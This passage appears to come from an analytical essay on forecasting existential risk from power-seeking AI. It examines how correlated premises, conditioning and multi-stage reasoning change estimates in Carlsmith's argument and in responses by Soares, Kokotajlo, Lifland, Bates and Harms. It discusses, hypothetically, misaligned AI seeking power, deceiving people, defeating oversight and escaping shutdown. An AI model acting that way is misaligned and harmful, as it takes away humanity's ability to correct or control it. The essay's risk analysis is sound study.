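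Someone might initially consider the ten reviewers equally likely to be right about the whole argument. If the first four premises then came true, they should give more weight to the reviewers who had thought those premises more likely. Kokotajlo's weight would rise from 10% to 32%, and Aschenbrenner's would fall below 4%. The probability that correction fails would be 74%, compared with the simple average of 55%. This is the rival-pictures effect from the previous section, with ten pictures instead of two.

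The new weights don't always favour pessimists about correction. Wallace thought failure was 75% likely, but his estimate would lose most of its weight because he gave premise 1 only a 10% chance.

The correlation between premises 4 and 5 is much less stable. It is only 0.33 across the ten reviewers, but rises to 0.80 without the anonymous software engineer. This reviewer gave a trillion-dollar failure a 10% chance, because they thought warning shots would probably prevent it, but gave correction a 90% chance of failing if one happened anyway. Those answers are consistent if a world that has ignored so many warnings is unlikely to respond well to a larger one.

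### Correlation between people

None of this shows that any single reviewer thinks correction depends on alignment difficulty. Suppose one reviewer gives both premises 20% and another gives both 80%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but each might think correction would be just as likely to fail if alignment were easy. Their answers may differ because of temperament, what they have read or how they understand the questions.

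Conversely, everyone in a group might believe that correction nearly always fails when alignment is very hard and usually succeeds otherwise. If they all gave the same two numbers, the table would show no correlation, because each person's conditional probability for premise 5 would already include the dependence.

The correlation between reviewers matters mainly for how to combine their forecasts. Because each reviewer's five numbers form a set, it is safer to multiply them first and then average the products across reviewers. Even then, the products may not be fully comparable, because some reviewers, such as Aschenbrenner, interpreted the premises differently.

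### Drawing each premise separately

A simulation that draws each premise's probability separately on every run and then multiplies them makes the same mistake as the forecaster who used 45% for premise 5. In the example with two independent causes, it would draw one kind of world to find the chance of damage and another to find the chance that correction fails. The average would be 29% × 45%, or about 13%, but the right answer is 29% × 61%, or about 18%. More runs would only make the 13% more precise. The simulation should instead draw the kind of world once per run and take both probabilities from it.

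Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave a range of 1% to 40%, which his own rough simulation narrowed somewhat. The simulation left out correlations between the premises that would widen the range again. If each of six premises is equally likely to get a high or a low probability, all six are high in only 1 of 64 runs when they are drawn independently, but in half of the runs when they always move together.

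### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used this kind of simulation to argue that the danger is smaller than most people in the field believe. He adapted Carlsmith's premises to a slightly different question, which assumes that human-level AI arrives and sets no deadline for the catastrophe. He then surveyed 42 readers of online AI risk forums.

On each of 5,000 runs, the simulation picked a respondent at random for each question and multiplied the chosen answers together. Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no signs of alien civilisations. His headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%, and just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%. He argued that a single low probability makes the whole product low, however high the others are.

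Open Philanthropy awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its 2023 contest for challenges to its views on AI. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

A commenter on the essay explained the main objection with two forecasters. One gives each of six stages a 10% chance and the other gives each 99%, so their overall estimates are one in a million and about 94%. If either might be right, the average is 47%. But if a simulation draws each answer separately from one of the two, the average is

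((10% + 99%) / 2)⁶ ≈ 2.6%.

Most runs mix the pessimist's answers with the optimist's, which produces a view that neither holds. The product is below 1% in 57 of the 64 possible combinations. The method therefore lowers the average and exaggerates how likely a low-risk world is.

Bates accepted that this was the strongest argument against his method, which he had already called "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". After another commenter suggested a check, he compared the simulation's results with those from multiplying each respondent's own answers.

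| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers lowered the ordinary average by nearly half. Some respondents had skipped questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the effect is similar in size to the one among Carlsmith's reviewers. Bates considered an effect of this size tolerable for a question where estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

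How he summarised the results made a larger difference. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product, which can then be converted back into a probability. For 1% and 50%, this gives about 9%, while the ordinary average is 25.5%. Low estimates therefore pull the geometric mean down much further than the ordinary average.

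Critics disagreed about whether that was a mistake. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement, Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting, wrote that the core problem was assuming that the stages were independent. He would have calculated each person's overall probability and then taken the geometric mean of the odds, because that method has the best record for predicting complex events. Applied to Bates's survey, this gives 2.3%.

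Another commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone would imply an overall risk of at least

7.6% × 35% ≈ 2.7%,

which already exceeds the 1.6% headline. This objection is decisive if the runs represent worlds we might actually live in, which is how Bates describes them. Sevilla's method is more defensible if they only represent differing opinions. But a forecaster who wants the probability of premise 5 across several kinds of world needs the ordinary average, with the weights updated for the damage.

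The survey also suggests that correction deserves particular care. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert thought correction would fail about three times in four, while the others thought it about as likely to fail as to succeed. According to Bates, this disagreement accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

### Do the superforecasters show the same pattern?

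*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the group's final medians for the six premises: 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The median is high for hard alignment (58%) but very low for failed correction (5%), which is the opposite of what the reviewers' pattern would suggest. But we can't tell from group medians whether the forecasters who worried about alignment also worried about correction.

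Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone, and 20 of them gave probabilities for both premises. The correlation between those two sets of probabilities is only 0.17. Multiplying the two average probabilities gives 9.3%, while multiplying each person's two probabilities and then averaging the results gives 10.2%. The superforecasters' average probability of failed correction rises only from 18% to 20% when each person is weighted by how likely they thought the first four premises were. Among the reviewers, the same weighting raises it from 55% to 74%.

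Some superforecasters gave very different probabilities for different parts of the estimate. One was certain that alignment would be hard, but gave a 0.001% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and a 1% chance that correction would fail. Another was certain that alignment would be hard and that a trillion-dollar failure would occur, but gave only a 20% chance that correction would fail.

The forecasters later debated the questions as a team, and others joined them. The median for hard alignment rose from 50% to 58%, while the median for failed correction fell from 13.5% to 5%. If the discussion had mainly changed people's general view of how dangerous AI is, both medians would probably have moved in the same direction.

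The final medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%. Failing to condition could produce such a gap, and the survey asked participants whether it had affected their answers. But the product of the medians doesn't generally equal the median of the products, and some people's answers were inconsistent for other reasons. In the first round, one forecaster's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. The fivefold gap is therefore poor evidence about the dependence.

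Both correlations are rough because the groups are so small. They also don't establish whether people in either group think alignment difficulty affects correction, even though the correlation is weak among superforecasters and strong among reviewers.

The same pattern appears when the two groups are combined. The reviewers thought the first four premises more likely than the superforecasters did, and also thought correction more likely to fail. If the two groups start with equal weight, as do the people within each group, the simple average for premise 5 is 37%. Giving more weight to those who thought the first four premises more likely raises it to 53%.

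## Checking an estimate by merging, splitting and reversing the steps

A forecaster can test an estimate like Carlsmith's 40% by dividing the same argument into different steps. Merging several steps, splitting one into parts, or estimating the chance of survival instead of catastrophe should leave the overall probability of catastrophe unchanged. If it changes, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

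### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post about Donald Trump. Someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a small number. Yudkowsky thinks three mistakes usually make that number too small.

One mistake in estimating the probability of a series of stages is to update too little after each stage. Even people who know that a late stage's probability must be conditional on the earlier ones change their minds far less when they suppose those stages have happened than they would if they saw them happen.

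People also ignore other ways the event could happen. If it can happen without one of the stages, multiplying by that stage's probability makes the event look less likely than it is.

Finally, people prefer middling probabilities to ones as high as 95%, so each extra stage lowers the product, and a motivated sceptic can keep lowering it by adding stages. Yudkowsky considers this especially dangerous for readers who have learned to fear overconfidence.

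His example was a forecast from the summer of 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's text, names Silver's six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and

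0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%.

By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 74%. That 74% requires roughly a 90% chance of passing one stage and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky says those estimates would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up. Trump also didn't need to pass the sixth stage, because he won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

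The stages were linked because early success was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and because it improved Trump's position. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to work in his favour.

This is weaker evidence against the original 2% than it looks. If Silver had used 74% for the last two stages together, he would have got

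0.5⁴ × 74% ≈ 4.6%,

which is still low. Arbital accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable. The markets also knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, while Silver could only have supposed that he passed them somehow, so 74% isn't exactly the figure Silver should have given.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used about thirty probabilities to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted more evidence about how well the method works before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

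Another commenter made a more specific objection. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make most of the later failures less likely. Like the objection to Carlsmith's fifth premise, this one identifies a fact that would make several steps more likely to come true together. A reader can check whether the estimate allowed for that fact, which isn't possible when an objection only counts the steps.

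### Merging steps

Soares applies Yudkowsky's point about middling numbers to Carlsmith's argument. If every answer drifts towards one half, an argument with six steps gives 1 in 64 and one with three steps gives 1 in 8. The vague uncertainty is the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes only from the number of steps.

Carlsmith had already tried a shorter version with three premises, which *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* quotes: APS systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are tempting to deploy, and deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. He gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-premise version.

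The last of the three merges his original premises 4 to 6, which multiply to

65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 25%.

If splitting had dragged his numbers down, the merged figure should be higher than 25%. It is lower, at 20%, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 25% assumes strong incentives to use APS systems and the 20% doesn't. If premise 3 has a 15% probability without strong incentives, the value that fits his other figures, then strong incentives exist in 91% of the worlds where the first two premises of the short version hold. Even if catastrophe never happened in the other 9%, the merged premise should have a probability of about

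91% × 25% ≈ 23%.

The different conditions explain some of the gap, and rounding may explain the rest. Either way, nothing here suggests that the number of steps lowered Carlsmith's estimate.

That is only mildly reassuring, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and could remember the first when he wrote the second. Merging also doesn't fix the problem of dependence on alignment difficulty, because a forecaster who forgets that alignment must be hard when estimating premise 5 can forget it just as easily when estimating the merged premise. The number of steps can't explain much of Carlsmith's disagreement with Soares, who gave the merged premise 95%.

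Ben Garfinkel's experience suggests a larger effect. His probabilities for the separate premises implied a total of only 0.4%, which surprised him a little because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the many steps might have biased his estimate downwards, even if the argument really does have that many. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

Too little conditioning on premise 5 can't fully explain the gap between the 0.4% implied by Garfinkel's six estimates and his overall guess of 2%. He put premise 5 at 30%, and closing the gap through that premise alone would mean multiplying it by five, to an impossible 150%. Spread evenly over all six premises, the same correction would multiply each by about 1.31, raising premise 5 to 39%. Alternatively, his six estimates may have been fine and his overall guess too high.

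### Arguments that really do have many steps

Carlsmith argues in defence that some claims really are conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen. If someone predicts that a person will be struck by lightning, bitten by a shark and then win the lottery, multiplying three small probabilities is the right response. Merging the three events into one question would make it easier to overlook how much has to happen. Since people often overestimate combinations, a direct guess that is higher than the product may be the less accurate of the two.

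But the prediction is so unlikely partly because nothing connects the three events. Someone who surfs during thunderstorms is more likely to encounter both lightning and sharks, and an encounter with either is evidence of the habit that leads to the other. The habit doesn't affect the chance of winning the lottery. Carlsmith's premises are more like the lightning and the shark, because hard alignment makes several of them more likely at once. They can all be necessary for the catastrophe and still have high conditional probabilities.

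### Reversing the claim

Carlsmith also restated his argument in terms of things going well. This rewording tests the original estimate only if someone estimates the chances of success without looking at the earlier figures, then checks whether each chance of success and the matching chance of failure add up to 100%. If the new numbers are calculated from the old ones, the two versions have to agree, because a 40% chance that correction fails becomes a 60% chance that it succeeds, and a 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 95% chance of avoiding it.

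Soares makes a more substantial change by arguing that survival requires many things to go right. Researchers may have to find a way to align very capable systems in time, every developer who matters may have to use it, and nobody may be able to release an unsafe system afterwards. If all three are necessary and each is given a 50% chance, humanity's chance of survival is only 1 in 8. Giving each step a middling probability therefore makes catastrophe look very likely, whereas it made catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's version, which multiplies the steps leading to catastrophe.

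Carlsmith's own explanation of the disagreement is that he gives more weight to hopeful possibilities on many questions, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves, how competently society behaves and whether it can correct failures. He therefore sees a real chance that many premises are false where Soares is above 90%, "and this adds up". How much it adds up depends on the correlations. Suppose that five premises each have a 20% chance of being false. If they are independent, at least one is false in

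1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of worlds. If they are all false in the same worlds, that figure is only 20%. Hope spread over many questions is worth much less when the answers tend to go wrong together.

Listing many ways to fail can make failure look too likely, a bias described in the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the true chance of each is 5%, the total is 40%, so overestimating each route by five percentage points adds 25 points to the result.

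### Starting from survival

Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, would start from stable good outcomes, which he compares to the win conditions of a board game, positions from which a player can be fairly confident of winning. Asking how to avoid catastrophe tends to make people think about whether a particular system will take over. Lifland would instead ask how humanity reaches a state in which nobody anywhere deploys a system that takes over. In one of his examples, the main developers agree to slow down, aligned AI systems below the APS level watch for dangerous ones, and researchers use the time to work on alignment.

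This matters for correction because shutting down the systems behind a trillion-dollar disaster doesn't produce such a state. Carlsmith agreed that a state where nobody deploys such systems is important and that his report could have stressed it more. He thought a broader definition of win conditions would cover too much, including people misusing aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even a forecaster who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable.

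Thomas Larsen, another critic of the six steps, points out that a false premise doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Even a small alignment tax could let careless companies outcompete careful ones. In their exchange on the report, Soares and Carlsmith mention further routes that the six premises miss, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of scientific curiosity. On Carlsmith's figures, premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 3 is false in

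65% × 80% × 60% ≈ 31%

of worlds. If only one in twenty of those worlds ended in catastrophe anyway, the total risk would rise from 5.1% to 6.7%. Larsen prefers a tree of possibilities that spells out what success requires as well as what disaster requires.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four main ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. Extremely powerful AI may prove too hard to build, or humanity may ban it. If people build it, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity, or humans may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The probability of each way assumes that the earlier ones have failed, so the last, which they call oversight, is the closest to correcting misaligned AI.

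If each of the four ways has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. Someone who trusts alignment most might give the four ways chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which leaves a 21.6% chance of destruction.

Cappelen and colleagues say that this approach moves the burden of proof to the sceptics, who must explain how humanity survives. A reply to them, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), says the approach assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asks what might prevent it. But destruction still requires everything on the list to fail, just as it requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to be true, so middling probabilities still lower the estimate. Adding a fifth way to survive, also at 50%, would cut it from 6.25% to about 3%.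 Soares's version has the opposite bias because he assumes humanity needs every safeguard, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume any one is enough.

The four ways also share causes. Cappelen and colleagues call their challenges structurally independent, but later note that AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to control. The 40% for oversight should already reflect this, because it is conditional on alignment having failed.

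Bans and oversight may even work against each other, because accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban and good oversight prevents accidents. In one scenario from the paper, a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the disaster never happens, nobody bans anything, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity.

### A dispute over five stages

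In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent AI agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, and a 30% chance that better methods then fail too. After that came a 40% chance that nobody shuts the AI down following a near miss, and an 80% chance that it is able to defeat humanity:

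90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% ≈ 2.6%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that this estimate contains all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky described. The blogger had expected this objection and said he was explicitly assuming that the other safeguards had failed. He also said his case differed from Silver's, because Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed the early ones, while a misaligned AI might be unable to kill everyone even if nobody had caught it.

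Harms replied that a number isn't conditional just because it is labelled that way, and he gave a good example. One of the blogger's reasons for expecting better methods to work is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning. But the number for that stage applies only if ordinary training, which relies on reinforcement learning, has already failed.

Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages. Together they imply a

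1 − (30% × 30%) = 91%

chance that one method or another works. A person who twice accepts 70% may hesitate to say 91% outright. If the blogger gave the merged stage 70%, his total would rise to 8.6%.

The fourth stage is the closest to correction. The blogger argues that before an AI can take over, it must go through a period when it is weaker but has similar aims. He expects that during this period it will try and fail to take over, kill a number of people or give itself away in a simulated test. Like Carlsmith, he cites the retreat from nuclear power, and he thinks people would certainly ban a new technology that had just killed millions. He gives shutdown a 60% chance in his list of stages but roughly 50% later in the review. Using 50% would make the total 3.2%.

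Harms splits this stage into five requirements. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, which would raise the blogger's total to 4.4%.

This split has the weakness Harms complains about, because a world that has noticed a dangerous AI, united against it and beaten it would probably be unusually willing to ban it. To keep the blogger's 60%, the requirements need an average probability of about 90% each, which isn't absurd when each assumes the ones before it have been met. Harms also shows how splitting can make an estimate too pessimistic. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable, they end up with a 63% chance that it kills everyone.

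Harms's factual objections are stronger. The blogger told him that the first murder by an AI, or its first long-running criminal enterprise, might be warning enough. Harms expects governments to respond to something worse, such as an AI-made bioweapon, by closing civilian research and racing to build superintelligence themselves. He also notes that Chernobyl didn't end nuclear power worldwide.

Neither Harms nor the blogger says much about how the difficulty of alignment would affect a ban. In Harms's paraphrase of the fourth stage, which the blogger accepted, the ban must slow AI development until researchers solve alignment. By that stage, ordinary training and better methods have both failed, so the ban may have to last a long time. The blogger's evidence is mostly about whether people would react, so it is little help in judging whether they would keep a ban going for fifty years.

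If shutdown works 20% of the time instead of 60%, its chance of failing doubles from 40% to 80%, and the total doubles to 5.2%. Even if shutdown never works, the total is only 6.5%. Most of the difference between the blogger's estimate and those of his more pessimistic critics must therefore come from the two alignment stages, which he gives only a 9% chance of both failing.

### Making the shared cause a premise

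In cases like this, Carlsmith advises making the shared cause a separate premise. The obvious candidate in the blogger's argument is that alignment is very hard. In the invented figures below, that premise has a 20% probability.

| | Alignment manageable (80%) | Alignment very hard (20%) | Average with the starting weights | Average after the earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training fails | 15% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
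| Better methods then fail | 10% | 80% | 24% | 52% |
| Shutdown then fails | 30% | 75% | 39% | 72% |

The starting weights give numbers close to the blogger's 30%, 30% and 40%. With his 90% for building the systems and 80% for their being able to win, the total is 2.0%. But once ordinary training has failed, the chance that alignment is very hard is already 60%, and once better methods have failed too, it is 92%. The correct total is

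90% × 30% × 52% × 72% × 80% ≈ 8.0%.

The blogger needn't accept these figures. If he thinks there is only a 5% chance that alignment is very hard, the same failure rates give a total of about 2.3%, slightly below his own estimate. He and Harms could then argue about whether 5% is right and how long a ban would hold if alignment is very hard.

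## How reviewers who expected correction to fail used the correlation

Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, both gave a 95% chance to premise 5, that correction would fail after a trillion dollars of damage. Eli Lifland gave it 80%. All three thought that Carlsmith's way of dividing the argument into steps makes estimates too low, and Soares and Kokotajlo thought this was partly because the steps are correlated. But a reviewer can also give premise 5 a high probability because they believe people would cope badly with misaligned AI in almost any world. The reviews contain both the correlation argument and this more direct pessimism, which support the 95% in different ways.

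### Changing only the correction step

Suppose that Carlsmith kept his other five numbers and replaced his 40% with 95%. His total would rise from 5% to

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 95% × 95% ≈ 12%.

Soares gave the six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The table shows the same substitution for each reviewer, followed by the reverse substitution.

| Reviewer | Product of the reviewer's six numbers | Carlsmith's total with the reviewer's premise 5 | Reviewer's total with Carlsmith's premise 5 |
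|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 12% | 29% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 12% | 18% |
| Lifland | 30% | 10% | 15% |

Most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith remains whichever numbers are used. Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's. Premise 5 accounts for a factor of 2.4, and premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, accounts for almost as much.

However, this test can hide the influence of a shared cause. In the three-world example, where easy, middling and hard alignment are equally likely, premises 3 and 4 both hold in 38% of worlds, correction fails in 71% of those, and humanity loses control in 27% overall. If a forecaster raises the probability of hard alignment to 60% and lowers the other two to 20% each, these figures become 55%, 82% and 45%. Somebody who copied only the new figure for premise 5 would get 38% × 82% = 31%, and might conclude that the two forecasts differ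 mainly about other things, even though they differ only about how hard alignment is likely to be.

So 12% is what Carlsmith would get if he changed his mind only about correction. If he came to agree with Soares about alignment, his estimates for premises 3, 4 and 5 would probably all rise. The difference in estimates would still reflect a disagreement about how likely alignment is to be hard, since two people can agree completely on how strongly the premises are linked and start from different views of alignment.

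### How much the correlation can add

A forecaster who fully expected the damage learns nothing from it. This limits how much of each reviewer's figure can come from the correlation.

The starting rate is the forecaster's estimate for premise 5 before treating the damage as evidence, such as the 42% in the three-world example. Supposing that premises 1 and 2 are true, Soares gives premises 3 and 4 a joint probability of 90% × 95% = 85.5%. Correction fails in 95% of those worlds, so his starting rate must be at least

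85.5% × 95% ≈ 81%.

It would be that low only if correction never failed in the other 14.5% of worlds. The evidence premises 3 and 4 give about the world can therefore account for at most 14 of his 95 percentage points.

| | Premises 3 and 4 both hold | Correction then fails | Lowest possible starting rate | Most the correlation can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 86% | 95% | 81% | 14 points |
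| Kokotajlo | 68% | 95% | 64% | 31 points |
| Lifland | 68% | 80% | 54% | 26 points |
| Carlsmith | 26% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The last column gives a high estimate of the correlation's effect. If correction would fail in half of the worlds that don't reach the damage, the correlation adds only about 7 points for Soares, 15 for Kokotajlo and 10 for Lifland.

Carlsmith's probabilities allow a much larger increase, because he considers the damage unlikely. With his numbers for premises 3 and 4, a starting probability of failure of only 25% could in principle rise to 95%, but only if correction failed almost every time in the worlds that reach the damage and never in the others. Anyone who arrives at 95% therefore needs a separate reason to think that correction is almost certain to fail once the damage has happened. The three reviewers offer different reasons, which concern what the AI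 systems can do and how well people respond.

### Soares and the underlying force

Soares describes an underlying force in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith's main candidates for this force were a fast or concentrated take-off, a generally incompetent response by civilisation, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general".

A fast take-off leads to 95% only if correction nearly always fails when take-off is fast. Soares's reason to think so is his claim that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. But that claim is about capability, and he would need to defend it even if the premises were unconnected.

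Incompetence is also a shared cause, but Soares already had evidence of it from the 2016 elections and the world's response to the coronavirus. He expects the period around the first dangerous systems to be more like the novel *Catch-22*, with everyone fumbling, than a war story in which people dutifully carry out a plan. Because he is already this sure that institutions will perform badly, he has little left to learn about them from premise 4, and most of this part of his 95% is direct pessimism.

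The correlation matters most for the third candidate, though mainly to readers who haven't made up their minds. Carlsmith sketched a two-step version of the argument around this candidate, in which the first step is that advanced AI arrives by 2070 and the second is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right that catastrophe is then very likely.

Suppose a reader who accepts premises 1 and 2 gives a 20% chance to Soares's numbers being right and an 80% chance to Carlsmith's. Before any damage, the reader's average for premise 5 is 51%. If premises 3 and 4 then come true, the probability of Soares's view rises to 45%, because he expected them and Carlsmith didn't. The estimate for premise 5 becomes

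(45% × 95%) + (55% × 40%) ≈ 65%.

The correlation adds 14 points for this reader, which is the most it could add for Soares. To reach 90%, the reader would have to start about 75% confident in Soares's view.

#### Alignment that is only fairly hard

Soares relies less on extreme alignment difficulty than readers might infer from his numbers. He expects alignment to be hard enough that people can't solve it between the time the first team has a sufficiently capable system and the time someone deploys one. He compares hoping for easier alignment than that to hoping that one's code won't have bugs. He doesn't expect alignment to be harder than any technical problem humanity has ever faced.

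On this view, correction usually fails in the middling worlds as well as the hard ones. That weakens the link between premises 3 and 5, because correction hardly depends on alignment difficulty if it fails at most levels of difficulty. Carlsmith objects mainly to the short window, since he expects people to have years to learn from advanced systems.

One reader of the exchange complained that neither Soares nor Carlsmith had shown how hard it is to give a trained system the intended objectives, and that this uncertainty "should preclude strong confidence in disaster scenarios". Soares could answer that his argument needs only moderate difficulty, but then the case for 95% would depend more on his views about time and competence, and Carlsmith disagrees with those too.

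Soares does use time as a shared cause. He would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI arrived after 2070, and he says most of humanity's chance of survival comes from having more time than he expects. His three-step version leaves 23% for outcomes other than the catastrophe it describes, and 15 of those 23 points are for worlds in which APS systems don't arrive by 2070.

#### Learning from a disaster

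*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, links alignment and correction more directly. It discusses the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA was close enough to a working rocket that its engineers could find out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. In aviation, detailed crash investigations have helped keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. AI developers understand their systems far less well, and may be unable to learn as much from a failure.

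Poor understanding would make safe systems harder to build and harder to repair after a disaster, so it plausibly raises the probabilities of premises 3 and 5 together. It matters less for other kinds of correction. A government can ban a machine that nobody understands, and may be more willing to ban it for that reason. Soares's conclusion that correction will fail therefore still depends on his separate claim that people would waste the warning.

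#### The difference between 69% and 77%

Soares's three-step version gives 85% × 95% × 95% ≈ 77%. He had guessed that the six-step version would give a lower figure, and he took its result of 69% as a sign that he also conditions his later numbers too weakly.

Soares gave the alignment premise 95% in one version and 90% in the other, which explains about half of the gap. The premise amounts to the same claim in both, because he is certain that the incentives in premise 2 exist. With 95% in both, the six steps multiply to 73%. Rounding could account for the rest. He chose his six numbers off the cuff, to the nearest 5%, and the merged last step at 95% is equivalent to two steps of about 97.5% each, which he could have rounded to 95%. The gap is therefore weak evidence that he neglected a correlation.

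### Kokotajlo and the time available

Kokotajlo gave the six premises 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, and his median date for the first was 2030. Carlsmith's summary of the review lists pessimism about civilisation's response and a concern about warning shots. Kokotajlo thinks a lot of optimism about AI depends on warning shots or is correlated with them, and he sees many ways suitable ones might never happen.

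He had already challenged the 5% total when Carlsmith published a draft in 2021. His check began with the chance that APS systems become possible by 2035. He put it at 60% and thought anything below 30% unreasonable, but expected Carlsmith to accept at least 10%. If the systems do arrive that early, take-off will probably be fast, and researchers will have had little time to work on alignment. He therefore thought an existential catastrophe about 50% likely in that case. Even the 10% figure then gives

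10% × 50% = 5%

by 2035, which uses up Carlsmith's whole estimate and leaves nothing for the next 35 years.

The date AI systems arrive is a plausible shared cause, because an early arrival could make alignment harder to achieve in time, early warnings scarcer and the response to a disaster slower. Kokotajlo granted that the date doesn't affect whether the systems try to deceive people or are willing to disempower humanity. But he thought it does affect their ability to disempower humanity, because it affects the speed of take-off.

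Carlsmith rejected the 50% figure. He argued that some APS systems could become possible by 2035 without developers being able to scale them quickly to far above human level at nearly every task. He was also less convinced that alignment would be hard, and he expected warning shots even if the systems came early.

His 40% could still be consistent with arrival date having a strong effect. In the invented example below, the dates and later premises together reproduce his figures.

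| When APS systems arrive | Chance of this | Chance that premises 2 to 4 then hold | Chance that correction then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| 2036 to 2070 | 50% | 15% | 16% |

The chance of reaching the damage is 6% + 7.5% = 13.5%, and the chance that correction then fails is

(6% × 70% + 7.5% × 16%) / 13.5% = 40%.

Early arrival accounts for less than a quarter of the worlds with APS systems but 44% of the worlds where the damage occurs. The chance of catastrophe given early arrival is 27%, well below Kokotajlo's 50%. Carlsmith must therefore be much more hopeful than Kokotajlo about early arrival, but the check doesn't settle whether he neglected the correlation.

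That difference again comes from direct views of how people respond. Kokotajlo argued that Carlsmith's reasons for hope are so general that they would also have supported putting the risk of nuclear winter in the twentieth century below 10%, and he thinks the real risk was higher. Carlsmith answered that he wasn't relying on reasons that general, and that he doubted a nuclear winter would lead to the permanent disempowerment or extinction of nearly everyone. Accepting Kokotajlo's lesson about human carelessness might therefore raise the probability of premise 4 a good deal and that of premise 5 less.

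### Lifland and the number of actors

Lifland gave 80% partly because many people could build a dangerous system, and all of them must be kept from deploying one. If that task is hard enough, very high probabilities of failure may be justified even though they feel overconfident.

The number of reckless developers can affect both how much damage AI does and whether correction succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are either three or thirty such developers, with equal probability. Each has an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that does a trillion dollars of damage. After a disaster, governments must stop every developer, and they have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one.

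| Reckless developers | Chance of the damage | Chance that correction then fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% |

The simple average for premise 5 is 61%. But most worlds that reach the damage have thirty such developers, and the correct figure is

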